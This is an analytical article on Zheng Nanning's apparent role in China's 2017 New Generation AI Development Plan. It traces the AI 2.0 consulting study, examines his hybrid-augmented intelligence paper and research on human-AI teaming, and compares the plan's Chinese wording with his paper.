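# Zheng Nanning's role in China's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan

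## How the plan came about, and Zheng Nanning's position before 2017

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan is the Chinese government's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) up to 2030. The State Council, China's cabinet, dated it 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. One of its five main technical directions is hybrid-augmented intelligence, which means AI that either includes a human in its operation or has a model of human cognition built into it. Zheng Nanning, an engineer at Xi'an Jiaotong University, published the main paper on that direction five months before the plan's release. Four months after the release, he joined the expert committee that advises the government on AI plans and projects. The timing suggests that he contributed to the plan, but the State Council names no authors for it, so how much he contributed can be judged only from indirect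 evidence.

### How expert advice reaches a State Council plan

Much of the technical content of Chinese science plans comes from outside the ministries, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering is one of the main channels. The academy is an honorary body whose elected members are called academicians, and it also advises the government. It runs large consulting studies in which academicians lead teams from universities, research institutes and state companies. If a study persuades the country's leaders, a ministry can commission the academy to work on a plan. Party and government bodies then review the draft, and the State Council issues the final plan in its own name.

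The academy studied manufacturing in a similar way. *走向新一代智能制造* ("Toward new-generation intelligent manufacturing"; Zhou Ji, 2018) describes a study that began in July 2016, when Zhou was the academy's president. The academy, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and two other bodies brought together several hundred academicians and experts, who produced a strategy report on intelligent manufacturing. With so many contributors, it is hard to credit any one of them with a particular idea.

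The AI plan is also anonymous. The Chinese text, the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), begins with a short notice to provincial governments and ministries, signed only by the State Council. The introduction in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the English version from a Stanford University project, also presents the plan as the State Council's document.

### The AI 2.0 initiative, 2015 to 2017

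The fullest chronology comes from Wu Fei, a computer scientist at Zhejiang University, who gave a talk at a workshop on research funding in January 2019. According to Wu (吴飞, 2019), in *交叉汇聚推动人工智能创新发展* ("Interdisciplinary convergence drives AI innovation"), the initiative began in July 2015 with a discussion of "AI 2.0" among three academicians: Zhou Ji, Xu Kuangdi (his predecessor as academy president) and Pan Yunhe (a computer scientist at Zhejiang University). "AI 2.0" was the name that Pan and the academy gave to a new stage of AI for which they wanted a national effort.

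On 21 December 2015 the academy approved a major consulting project under Pan to study China's strategy for developing AI 2.0. At the project's launch meeting in Beijing on 22 March 2016, Pan presented a general report and six groups presented research plans for their topics. The meeting also changed the project's timetable, because unnamed leaders had advised that AI work should "lay eggs along the way", meaning that it should yield usable results before the research was complete. In mid-May 2016, with the study still under way, the team sent the government a proposal for a major national science programme on AI 2.0.

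On 17 July 2016, about two months after the proposal, the team met in Shanghai to hear the central leaders' written instructions on it. Chinese leaders use such instructions, usually brief comments on the document itself, to tell officials to act on a piece of advice. In September the academy set up an expert committee to work on the plan. *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), a Fudan University notice about the dean of its institute for brain-inspired intelligence, dates the committee's founding meeting to 1 September. It also states that the Ministry of Science and Technology had commissioned the academy to draw up a medium- and long-term strategy for leadership in AI by 2030.

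Wu records that the text then went through three high-level reviews, by the national leading group on reform of the science and technology system, the State Council's executive meeting, and the Standing Committee of the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body. Any of these reviews could have changed the text, but Wu does not describe any changes.

The academy accepted the finished AI 2.0 study only in April 2018, nine months after the plan's release, so the study's final report cannot have been the source of the plan. If the study's topic groups influenced the text, they did so through the proposal of May 2016, through interim work, or through people who also served on the drafting committee. The Ministry of Science and Technology announced the Strategic Advisory Committee on 15 November 2017, also after the plan's release, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of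 China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, a guide from a research centre at Georgetown University. Zheng's seat on the committee is therefore evidence of his standing after the plan and does not show that he helped draft it.

### Pan Yunhe's argument for AI 2.0

Pan made the case publicly at the end of December 2016, after drafting had begun. In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016), he argued that AI's development depends on research and on the "information environment", meaning the data, networks and social demands around it. He thought the information environment was the stronger force.

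Pan's evidence was three setbacks in the history of AI: the British government's Lighthill report of 1973, which dismissed much of the field; Japan's fifth-generation computer project, which had spent $850 million by 1992 without solving its main technical problems; and Cyc, an attempt begun in 1984 to write down all of human common sense. He argued that in each case the work did not fit the changing information environment. Search engines and big data, for example, overtook Cyc, whose builders entered knowledge by hand. Pan concluded that machines should acquire knowledge from their surroundings automatically.

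Three cases are little evidence for a law of technological history, and they do not fit it equally well. Pan said that AI was still in its infancy at the time of the Lighthill report, which is a different explanation from a mismatch with the environment. But his practical argument depends only on the weaker claim that phones, sensors and the internet had given AI new material and new uses. He added that cyberspace had become a third "space" alongside the physical and the human, and he listed "man-in-the-loop" computing among the methods that this change had made possible.

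From this he derived five directions for research:

- **Big-data-based intelligence** turns large amounts of data into usable knowledge. Pan's example was AlphaGo, the program from Google DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. He also wanted methods that were easier to explain and to generalise than deep learning.
- **Internet crowd intelligence** organises many people online to solve a problem together. In the game EyeWire, 165,000 volunteers from 145 countries helped to map nerve cells in the retina.
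- **Cross-media intelligence** combines text, images, sound and video, so that a machine can reason across all of them.
- **Human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence** joins people and computers in one system that performs better than either alone.
- **Autonomous-intelligent systems** are machines such as driverless vehicles and drones. Pan expected more from them than from robots built to resemble animals or people.

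The name of Zheng's subject thus appeared in print two months before his paper. Pan argued for cooperation between people and machines because he thought that machines could surpass people in specialised fields but were unlikely to do so in general intelligence within 60 years, a forecast that now looks doubtful. He also wrote that human and machine intelligence were different in kind, and that combining them could give a result of "1 + 1 > 2". His examples were wearable devices, intelligent vehicles, exoskeletons and surgery in which people and machines work together. The case for cooperation does not depend on the 60-year forecast, since a person and a machine can complement each other as long as each is better at something.

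Pan contrasted this cooperation with the simulation of human intelligence by a computer. Zheng later counted one kind of simulation, software or hardware modelled on how the brain perceives and reasons, as a second form of hybrid-augmented intelligence. Pan did not credit anyone with the idea. His passages on it have no citations, and none of the 27 works in his reference list is by Zheng. The term could therefore have come from Pan, from Zheng's group or from discussion among the academicians.

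Pan based his case for a national programme on demand. China was urbanising and industrialising at once, more than 330 of its cities had "intelligent city" projects, and sales of industrial robots had risen by 54% to 56,000 in 2014. He urged the country to plan and carry out a strategy as soon as possible. By then the leaders had already responded to the academy's proposal and the ministry had commissioned the strategy, though readers outside the government could have taken his call as a new appeal.

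After the plan came out, Pan presented it as part of the same undertaking. His editorial, *2018 special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2018), began with the plan and then cited his own earlier papers on next-generation AI. In his summary, the plan called for theoretical breakthroughs in all five areas and in two more, brain-like computing and quantum intelligent computing. The drafters evidently kept Pan's five directions and added to them.

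### Zheng's career and research programmes

Zheng was already a senior figure in Chinese engineering when he began this work. According to Xi'an Jiaotong University's *郑南宁教授简介* ("Profile of Professor Zheng Nanning"), he received his doctorate from Keio University in Japan in 1985 and became a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong's Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics. The university lists his fields as computer vision and pattern recognition, cognitive computing, and AI systems and their computing hardware. The Chinese Association of Automation (2026), of which he is a former president, also lists autonomous driving.

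Self-driving cars lead naturally to the hybrid idea, because a car has to interpret a street full of people and may have to share control with its driver. Pan also used intelligent vehicles as an example of hybrid systems. This makes Zheng a plausible choice for the subject, although neither biography explains how the academy chose him.

He also had long experience of how the state directs research. The association records that the Chinese Academy of Engineering elected him in 1999, that he was president of Xi'an Jiaotong University from 2003 to 2014, and that he sat on the State Council's committee for academic degrees from 1998 to 2018. He was also chief scientist for information technology in the 863 Programme, a national high-technology research effort founded in March 1986. The association gives no years for that post, but the government merged the programme into a new funding system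 in 2016, so Zheng must have held the post before the AI plan appeared.

His ties to the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, were equally old. The foundation gave him its award for distinguished young scholars in 1995, and in 2000 it chose his team for its first round of grants to innovative research groups, according to the university. It later ran a major research plan on the cognitive computing of visual and auditory information, a subject within Zheng's fields. If he took part, that research plan would be the most direct link between his earlier research and the part of hybrid-augmented intelligence that imitates the brain. But his role and its dates are unconfirmed, and the association's biography, which lists his other national posts, does not mention the research plan.

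### Zheng's place in the academy's study

One document does tie Zheng by name to the hybrid-intelligence part of the AI 2.0 study. Wu's slides include a table of the project's topic groups and their heads:

| Topic | Leader | Leader's institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Big-data AI | Pan Yunhe | Zhejiang University |
| 2. Crowd intelligence | Li Wei | Beihang University |
| 3. Cross-media intelligence | Gao Wen | Peking University |
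| 4. Human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence | Zheng Nanning | Xi'an Jiaotong University |
| 5. Autonomous unmanned systems | Wu Cheng | Tsinghua University |
| 6. Innovative applications | Li Bohu | China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation |
| 7. Integration group | Pan Yunhe | Zhejiang University |

Xu Yangsheng was Zheng's deputy on topic four. Wu also lists all the topic leaders as Pan's deputies in the integration group. If that group did what its name implies, Zheng had a say in how the parts fitted together as well as in his own part.

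Wu was well placed to know. He had published with Pan on cross-media retrieval as early as 2008. He was also the lead author of *人工智能的回顾与展望* ("Artificial intelligence: review and prospects"; Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), a review that discussed priorities for the National Natural Science Foundation. His co-authors included Pan, Zheng and three of the foundation's staff. Wu's closeness to the project may have coloured his account of its success, but it gave him no obvious reason to misstate who led a topic.

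The table's wording is less certain than the names, because Wu showed the table three years after the study began. When he describes the March 2016 launch meeting, he calls the fourth topic "human-machine collaborative hybrid intelligence", without the word "augmented", which appears in Pan's December paper. Somebody may have added the word between March and December, or Wu may have paraphrased. It is unclear from his slides which happened.

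A larger gap in the record is the membership of the expert committee of September 2016, the body closest to the drafting. Fudan University identifies its dean as a member. Wu describes the founding meeting but does not list the participants. Zheng led topic four, so he was probably a member or contributor, but this does not prove that he was either, much less that he wrote the passages on hybrid-augmented intelligence.

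The study's results began to reach journals while the committee was at work. In January 2017 *Frontiers of Information Technology & Electronic Engineering*, a journal that Pan edited, published a special issue on AI 2.0. *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2017) introduced six review papers, whose subjects largely followed the division of topics in the academy's study. Li Wei was the first author of the review on crowd intelligence, and Li Bohu of the one on manufacturing. The others covered big data, cross-media analysis, machine perception and unmanned systems. Hybrid-augmented intelligence was the only one of the five directions without a review. Zheng's paper on it came out in the next issue, in February, five months after the expert committee first met. He may therefore have been publishing ideas that his group had already passed to the drafters.

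## What Zheng's February 2017 paper proposed

*Hybrid-augmented intelligence* (Zheng, Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2017) is a 27-page survey that Zheng wrote with eight co-authors. They start from the premise that machines "are unable to completely replace humans", however intelligent they become, because human life is uncertain and vulnerable and many of the problems people face are open-ended. They conclude that AI should take the hybrid form that Pan had named. Pan had offered mainly examples, and Zheng and his co-authors set out how such systems might work.

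Zheng and colleagues submitted the paper on 16 January 2017, and the journal accepted it six days later. That is unusually quick for a long survey, so the editors had probably arranged for it in advance.

The authors define two forms of hybrid-augmented intelligence:

- **The human-in-the-loop form** makes a person a permanent part of the system. When the computer produces a result with low confidence, the person makes the further judgement and so influences the outcome.
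- **The cognitive-computing form** uses brain-like software or hardware to improve the computer's perception, reasoning and decision-making.

Only the human-in-the-loop form needs a human while it runs. A cognitive-computing system could work alone and still count as "hybrid", because its human contribution is a model of how people think. Claims about the benefits of teamwork therefore apply only to the human-in-the-loop half of the definition.

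### How the human-in-the-loop form works

The process runs in a cycle:

1. The machine learns from training data and predicts an answer for a new case.
2. It estimates how confident it is in that answer.
3. If the confidence is high, the answer stands. If it is low, the system refers the case to a person.
4. The person confirms the answer or corrects it.
5. The system adds the correction to its training data and knowledge base, so that it can handle similar cases better next time.

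Both halves of this cycle predate 2017. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, traces the referral step back to C. K. Chow's rule for rejecting uncertain cases. In its simplest version, if the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *d* for a referral, the machine should refer any case where its chance of being right is below 1 − *d*. Steps 4 and 5 resemble active learning, in which people label the examples a system is least certain about.

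An invented example shows how referral can help. Suppose a machine handles 1,000 cases. It is confident about 900 and right on 98% of those. On the other 100, it would be right 70% of the time and a person 90%.

| | Machine alone | With referral |
|---|---|---|
| 900 confident cases | 882 right, 18 wrong | 882 right, 18 wrong |
| 100 uncertain cases | 70 right, 30 wrong | 90 right, 10 wrong |
| All 1,000 cases | 952 right | 972 right |

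Referral removes 20 of the 48 errors and requires 100 human judgements. The person never sees the 18 confident errors, which make up most of the 28 that remain. Updating the training data does little about them, since the corrections all come from cases in which the machine's confidence was low. Somebody would have to check confident answers as well, which is slow because a random sample of 45 of the 900 would turn up about one error.

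The result therefore depends heavily on how well the machine's confidence predicts its accuracy. In *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), an inspection system for industrial surfaces accepts its own answer only under strict conditions, including a confidence threshold of 0.90. It made no errors in the 33 cases it decided alone, and both of its mistakes went to human review. That is encouraging, but 33 cases without an error are compatible with a true error rate of nearly 9%, and the system decided few cases alone. Medical language models did much worse in *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026). Annotators judged that a clinician would decline to answer 38 of 49 altered questions, but the model declined to answer only 5 of those 38.

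The example also assumes that people judge a referred case as well as they would without a machine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat hospital patients with acute breathing failure. The analysis covered conditions on which the AI's prediction was wrong or otherwise marked for withholding. Clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its predictions. Replacing those predictions with the message "the model defers to you" recovered part of the loss. However, clinicians who saw the message failed to treat more conditions that needed treatment than they did without AI. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although the researchers had told them not to.

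This test favored referral because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, while a real system has only its confidence score. In the invented example, half of the gain would disappear if referral lowered the person's accuracy from 90% to 80%.

"Human in the loop" can also suggest more control than this process gives. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, reserve the term for a person who acts as a "gate", without whom the process produces no decision. By that standard, the person in the example is in the loop for only 100 of the 1,000 cases.

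### How the cognitive-computing form works

The cognitive-computing form has three main elements: intuitive reasoning, causal models, and the evolution of memory and knowledge.

Zheng's group treats intuition as a way to choose a good starting point for a search. Many problems amount to finding the lowest point of a cost function. A simple search takes small steps downhill from its starting point, so it can get stuck in a shallow valley. For example, the function x⁴ − 4x² + x has two valleys. A search that starts at x = 1 stops near x = 1.35, where the cost is about −2.6. A search that starts at x = −1 reaches the deeper valley near x = −1.47, where the cost is about −5.4. Experienced people often start close to a good answer without being able to say why, and Zheng's group wanted machines to do the same.

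The paper's example is AlphaGo. A game of Go has far too many possible continuations for a computer to examine. AlphaGo used one neural network to pick out promising moves and another to estimate the chance of winning from a position, and it concentrated its search on the moves that looked best. It had learned from human games and from playing against itself, but no person helped it during a match. AlphaGo is a good example of the cognitive-computing form because it acquired what had seemed to be a human strength, though it fits poorly with the view that machines will always need people beside them.

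A causal model represents which events cause which others. A system with such a model can predict the effect of an action it has never seen, which a system that has learned only correlations may fail to do. On this subject, the paper cites psychology experiments on how infants perceive causes, as well as research on learning causal relations from video.

For memory, they cited a theory that the brain has two learning systems: the hippocampus, which stores individual events quickly, and the neocortex, which builds up general knowledge slowly. They also cited neural networks that can read from and write to a separate memory. Knowledge would then "evolve" as the system gained experience, without a programmer entering each fact.

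Self-driving cars bring these elements together, since they have to understand a visual scene, relate it to what they remember, and reason about what may happen next. The paper uses the idea of a cognitive map, an internal picture of one's surroundings, which the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 to explain how rats find their way through mazes. The Chinese abstract also mentions a method that the English abstract leaves out, "competitive-adversarial" cognitive learning, with autonomous driving as its application. In adversarial learning, one network produces artificial examples while another tries to tell them from real ones, and both improve through the competition. This could be useful for driving, because ordinary road data contain few accidents.

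The survey proposed a direction for research but did not show that imitating the brain was the best way to achieve these abilities. The large language models that now lead the field acquired much of their skill from huge amounts of text and further training on tasks, without a separately designed cognitive map or causal model.

### The applications

The paper ends with seven uses: managing industrial complexity and risk, joint decision-making in companies, online learning, medicine and health care, public safety and security, driving shared between a person and a computer, and cloud robotics, in which robots draw on data and computing power over a network. The range is wide enough to interest many ministries and industries. The paper's medical references include work on IBM's Watson system and on robot-assisted surgery.

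These are illustrations drawn largely from other people's work. To support their most attractive claim, that joining human and machine abilities gives "1 + 1 > 2", Zheng and his co-authors needed an experiment comparing a person, a machine and the two together, but they did not run one.

### Do people and machines do better together?

Pan had used the same formula. It most naturally means that the pair does better than either the person or the machine alone. *Human–Machine Hybrid Augmented Intelligence*, a book chapter from Xi'an Jiaotong and Zhejiang universities, includes this in the definition, describing the joint system as "stronger than human or machine alone". Researchers call that result synergy. They call a weaker result, in which the pair merely does better than the person alone, augmentation.

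Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers, which gave 370 comparisons. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples.

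On average, combinations of people and AI performed substantially better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average hides large differences between tasks. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One team got both results with the same experimental design. When classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

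The results also varied by type of task. There was a loss (−0.27) when people chose from fixed options and a gain (0.19) when they created something, though the gain was too uncertain to rule out zero.

These figures are evidence against "1 + 1 > 2" as a general rule, but only indirect evidence about Zheng's process. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's advice and then made the final decision, whereas in Zheng's design the machine handles the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a person. Only three of the experiments divided up the task in advance, and their average result (0.22) was again too uncertain to rule out zero.

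*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023. In a much larger follow-up, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) examined 420 papers on experiments with generative AI. Even with this newer AI, combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better partner (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on the 171 of 1,955 comparisons that also measured the AI alone. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

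One finding in the follow-up favours Zheng's view, since combinations of people and AI did better on both measures when they handled different parts of the task. The experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, so this is a reason to test division of labour directly but does not yet prove that it works.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the machine. They rechecked the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis and found that only ten reported experiments that gave participants the right answer after each case. Studies with such feedback tended towards synergy (0.12) and studies without it towards a loss (−0.17), although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The objection is reasonable, but no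 study in the set deliberately varied feedback. Zheng's cycle has a similar gap, since it sends the person's corrections back to the machine but has no step that tells the person whether those corrections were right.

In medicine, how well doctors and AI perform together depends on the task. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial in which 70 clinicians worked on diagnostic problems. They scored 75% with ordinary resources, 85% with an AI partner when the AI gave its opinion first, and 82% when the clinician did. The AI alone scored 90%, but the difference between its score and the teams' was not statistically significant. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a single-centre study of end-of-life care, doctors and AI did better together than either did alone. Health professionals gave high marks to 85% of the explanations they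 produced together, 65% of those by doctors alone and 53% of those by AI alone.

*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies. It found better results when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other, as happens in Zheng's referral step.

### Two reasons for keeping people in the system

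If pairing people with AI helps mainly where people outperform the AI, the case for Zheng's design depends on how long people keep that advantage. Only one of the two arguments Zheng and colleagues gave assumes that it will last.

Zheng and his co-authors argued that machines lack some abilities people have. They cited two old problems in logic-based AI: nobody can list all the conditions an action requires or all of its consequences. They also cited work showing that neural networks misclassify images altered too slightly for a person to notice. Because people can cope with vague language and unfamiliar situations, they argued, a person should take over when the machine meets a situation its training didn't cover.

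By late 2026 this argument is much weaker, and the making of *AutoAnalysis* is a counterexample. AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 models screened 15,495 records, read the promising papers, decided which ones qualified and extracted the results, with little human involvement. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude then checked the figures from 30 papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. The checks were small, and the two systems disagreed about some papers' eligibility. But reading studies with varied designs and judging whether they fit a set of criteria is open-ended work, and much of it would have been beyond the machines of 2017.

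A list of machines' current weaknesses cannot show that people will be needed "no matter how intelligent machines are", because each weakness justifies human help only while it lasts, and only if the person is better at that part of the job. A narrower version of the argument still holds, since Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person who catches rare but very serious errors may be worth including even where AI is more accurate on average.

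The argument from value is that machines exist to serve people, so people are the final judges of what counts as a good result. Better machines do not weaken this argument, because predicting the consequences of a choice accurately does not settle which consequences to prefer. A hospital with more accurate diagnosis still has to decide how many unnecessary treatments it will accept to avoid missing a necessary one. *AutoAnalysis* likewise delegated the reading to machines, but people had chosen its question and criteria.

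Yet the argument from value does not lead to the process that Zheng's group described. People can exercise this kind of authority before a system runs, by setting its limits and revising them as they see the results. Baum and Laux call this "anticipatory". Low confidence is also a poor sign that a case raises a question of value, since a machine can have high confidence in its prediction when the moral stakes are high. A system designed around human values would refer cases to people based on the stakes as well as the machine's confidence.

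## How the July 2017 plan describes hybrid-augmented intelligence, and what can be traced to Zheng

Hybrid-augmented intelligence appears in the plan's goals for 2020 and 2030 and in all three of its technical lists, on basic theory, key technologies and support platforms. Part of the theory passage is almost identical to the Chinese abstract of Zheng's paper. This match is the best evidence that his group's ideas reached the plan, but it does not show how.

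### Where the direction appears in the plan

The State Council set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. By 2020, China was to make "important progress" in the theory and core technology of all five directions that Pan had named. The 2025 goals name none of the five and emphasise AI that can learn on its own. By 2030, China was to achieve "major breakthroughs" in several fields, including brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence ("swarm" is DigiChina's word for what Pan called crowd intelligence). The 2030 goals don't name Pan's other two directions, big data and cross-media intelligence.

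These research goals don't define what would count as a breakthrough. The industry goals are much more precise and call for the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 1 trillion yuan by 2030.

Pan's five directions also come first in the plan's list of basic theories, ahead of advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing. The Ministry of Science and Technology later listed hybrid-augmented intelligence as one of "five directions" (五大方向) in its 2020 guide for researchers applying to the 2030 AI major project (*科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*).

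On theory, the State Council wanted researchers to work out how people and machines can understand a situation and learn to make decisions together. It also wanted theories of intuitive reasoning and causal models, and of memory and the evolution of knowledge. Box 1, which lists research topics, divides the subject into seven parts:

- hybrid-augmented intelligence with a "human in the loop";
- ways to extend what people can do through close partnership with machines, including coordination between brains and machines;
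- intuitive reasoning and causal models for machines;
- associative memory, which retrieves a stored item from a related cue, and methods for the evolution of knowledge;
- learning methods for complex data and tasks;
- collaborative computing for cloud robots;
- understanding of real-world situations, and cooperation in groups of people and machines.

The passage on key technologies is closer to engineering. It covers models that combine perception with action, sensors that do part of the computing, and general-purpose hybrid computing architectures. Engineers were to use these to build systems that adapt to their surroundings on their own and systems in which groups of people and machines work together. Box 2 adds driving shared between a person and a machine, online intelligent learning, a framework for cognitive computing, and a hybrid framework for "parallel management and control".

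Box 3 has seven support platforms for hybrid-augmented intelligence. Two of them, AI supercomputing centres and a large-scale computing environment, would supply computing power. The other five have particular uses:

- online education;
- a "human-in-the-loop" driving brain, meaning the part of a vehicle's system that interprets the road and decides what to do;
- analysis of complexity and risk in industrial development;
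- safe operation of nuclear power plants;
- development and testing of shared driving.

Cooperation between people and machines also appears outside these lists. The State Council expected it to become the main way of producing goods and providing services. In medicine, the council wanted surgical robots and treatment plans based on it. These passages show that officials saw a broad economic use for the idea, but the passages are too general to trace to any one researcher.

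### Comparing the Chinese wording

English readers can easily miss how close the two texts are, because DigiChina translated the name of the direction in several ways, including "hybrid enhanced" and "blended and enhanced" intelligence, and used "recall" where the journal's English abstract has "memory". The State Council's Chinese text is therefore the better basis for comparison.

| Wording in the plan | Place in the plan | Counterpart in Zheng's paper | Closeness |
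|---|---|---|---|
| 直觉推理与因果模型 (intuitive reasoning and causal models) | Theory passage | 直觉推理与因果模型 | Identical |
| 记忆与知识演化 (memory and knowledge evolution) | Theory passage | 记忆和知识演化 | One character differs |
| 人在回路 (human in the loop) | Boxes 1 and 3 | 人在回路 | Identical |
| 认知计算框架 (framework for cognitive computing) | Box 2 | 认知计算 (cognitive computing) | Same term |
| 情境理解 (understanding of situations) | Theory passage and Box 1 | 视觉场景理解 (understanding of visual scenes) | Related, but narrower in the paper |
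| 云机器人 (cloud robots) | Box 1 | One of the seven applications | Same subject |
| 平行管理与控制 (parallel management and control) | Box 2 | Citations of a co-author's work on parallel systems | Indirect |
| 脑机协同 (brain-machine coordination) | Box 1 | Absent from the abstract and keywords | No clear match |
| 新型传感器件 (new types of sensor) | Technology passage | Absent from the abstract and keywords | No clear match |

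The phrases in the top two rows matter most. They appear next to each other in the same order in both texts, and 15 of their 16 characters are the same, excluding punctuation. The exception is the second "and", for which Zheng and colleagues used 和 and the drafters used 与. The plan has the same wording in the State Council's official gazette as on the government's website, so the match does not come from a copying error.

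All of these subjects were familiar by 2017, so a shared interest in causal models or memory alone would prove nothing. But two independent authors would have no obvious reason to pair intuitive reasoning with causal models and then put memory next to the evolution of knowledge. The two texts almost certainly have a common origin, or one borrowed from the other.

The phrase "human in the loop" is much weaker evidence of Zheng's influence. Engineers had used it for years, and Pan had listed "man-in-the-loop" computing in his own article. The same goes for the term "cognitive computing."

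The plan's placement of cognitive computing is more revealing, because it is closer to Zheng's paper than to Pan's article. The drafters followed Zheng's definition, which is broader than Pan's and includes the cognitive-computing form, and put intuition, causal models, memory and a framework for cognitive computing under the hybrid heading. They could have put some of this elsewhere, since the plan has a separate entry for brain-inspired computing and also mentions models of cognitive computing under big data.

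The plan's entry on "parallel management and control" uses a term associated with Wang Feiyue, the ninth author of Zheng's paper and a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. DigiChina translated the phrase as "simultaneous management and control", which obscures the connection. In a parallel system, researchers run an artificial model beside a real factory, city or other organisation, try out decisions on the model, and use the results to manage the real one. Zheng's paper cites Wang's 2004 article on parallel systems and a 2016 article he co-wrote on "parallel intelligence". If the entry came from one of the paper's nine authors, Wang is a more likely source than Zheng.

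The plan leaves out some of the paper's more specific ideas, including referring low-confidence cases to a person, the cognitive map, and "competitive-adversarial" learning. A national plan would naturally omit such detail, but the drafters therefore took up the paper's categories more clearly than its mechanisms. The plan also includes computing clusters and new sensors, which look like an attempt to support hybrid systems with hardware and have little to do with the paper's argument.

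### Comparing the applications

Four of the plan's five platforms with a particular use correspond to applications in the paper. Zheng's group discussed industrial complexity and risk, online learning, and driving shared between a person and a computer, and two of the platforms relate to driving. The fifth platform is for nuclear power, which is not one of the paper's seven application areas. It could come under industrial risk or public safety, but the decision to give it its own platform may just as well have come from officials or the nuclear industry.

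Education and driving would probably appear in any national AI plan written in 2017. Treating the complexity and risk of industrial development as a use for hybrid intelligence is more unusual, so the match with that platform is better evidence of a link.

Shared driving at least fits Zheng's earlier work. The paper cites a 2004 article on driver assistance and safety warnings that he co-wrote, so this was an established interest of his, not one the group took up to suit the academy's study. But other engineers had also worked on driver assistance, and several could have suggested it to the drafters.

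The paper's remaining applications are cloud robotics, joint decision-making in companies, medicine, and public safety. The plan lists cloud robotics among the theory topics but does not list the other three under the hybrid heading. It has separate passages on medicine and public safety, and its passage on business mentions decision-support systems. The drafters may have moved these subjects to the parts of the plan organised by sector, or arrived at them independently.

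### How capable the machines should become

The two texts differ most in their ambitions for machines. The State Council wanted hybrid-augmented intelligence whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels" (接近或超过人类智能水平). Zheng and his co-authors held that machines, however intelligent, could not completely replace people.

These positions do not strictly contradict each other. A machine could think as well as a person while people still decide what it should be used for. A hybrid system that includes a person could exceed human ability even if the machine alone does not.

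But the word "approach" fits badly with that second reading, because a system that includes a competent person should already perform at about a human level. The target makes more sense for the cognitive-computing form, in which the machine can work alone. This reading puts the target in tension with the paper, since a machine that learned and thought better than people would presumably also be better at many of the open-ended problems that Zheng's group thought required people.

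The wording of the plan's sentence may still come partly from the abstract, which opens with the long-term goal of making machines "learn and think like human beings". The Chinese for "learning and thinking" is 学习和思考 in the abstract and 学习与思考 in the plan. DigiChina translates the plan's phrase as "learning and reflection", which makes the resemblance harder to see. This is only weak evidence, since the pairing was already common, and Zheng's group cited a 2016 article called "Building machines that learn and think like people".

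The higher target is easier to explain by the plan's overall style. The drafters also called for "superhuman sensing" in the passage on cross-media intelligence. They seem to have set targets at or above human ability in more than one field, and nothing connects the choice to Zheng in particular.

### Human control and "controllable" AI

The State Council also called for the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI" (安全、可靠、可控). The passage is about AI's effects on the country rather than keeping a person in the loop. It lists changes in employment, damage to law and social ethics, invasion of privacy, and challenges to the norms of international relations. A later passage on regulation calls for supervising the whole process from the design of algorithms to their use, with accountability for designers and oversight of applications.

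Zheng's group treated loss of control as a problem within a single system, where a person could take over from the machine. Having a person ready to take over could make one vehicle or medical system safer, but would do little about unemployment or the misuse of personal data. A government could also regulate AI strictly and still allow systems that run without a person.

The plan's passages on hybrid-augmented intelligence do not present it as a way to control AI, and the passages on safety and regulation do not mention it. The closest the plan comes to linking the two is a call, in the part on law and ethics, for an ethical framework for human-machine cooperation (人机协作的伦理框架). Many advisers could have raised that general concern, and there is no good reason to credit Zheng with the plan's language on control.

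### How the shared wording could have arisen

The simplest explanation is that the drafters read the paper and used its list, which the dates allow. The journal dates the paper's print publication to February 2017, while Higher Education Press's page gives 20 March. Even the later date is more than three months before the State Council dated the plan.

However, the academy's expert committee had begun work months before Zheng submitted the paper, so Zheng's group could have taken the list from an existing draft of the plan. Only a dated draft, or an account from someone who wrote that passage of the plan, could show whether the list appeared first in the plan or the paper.

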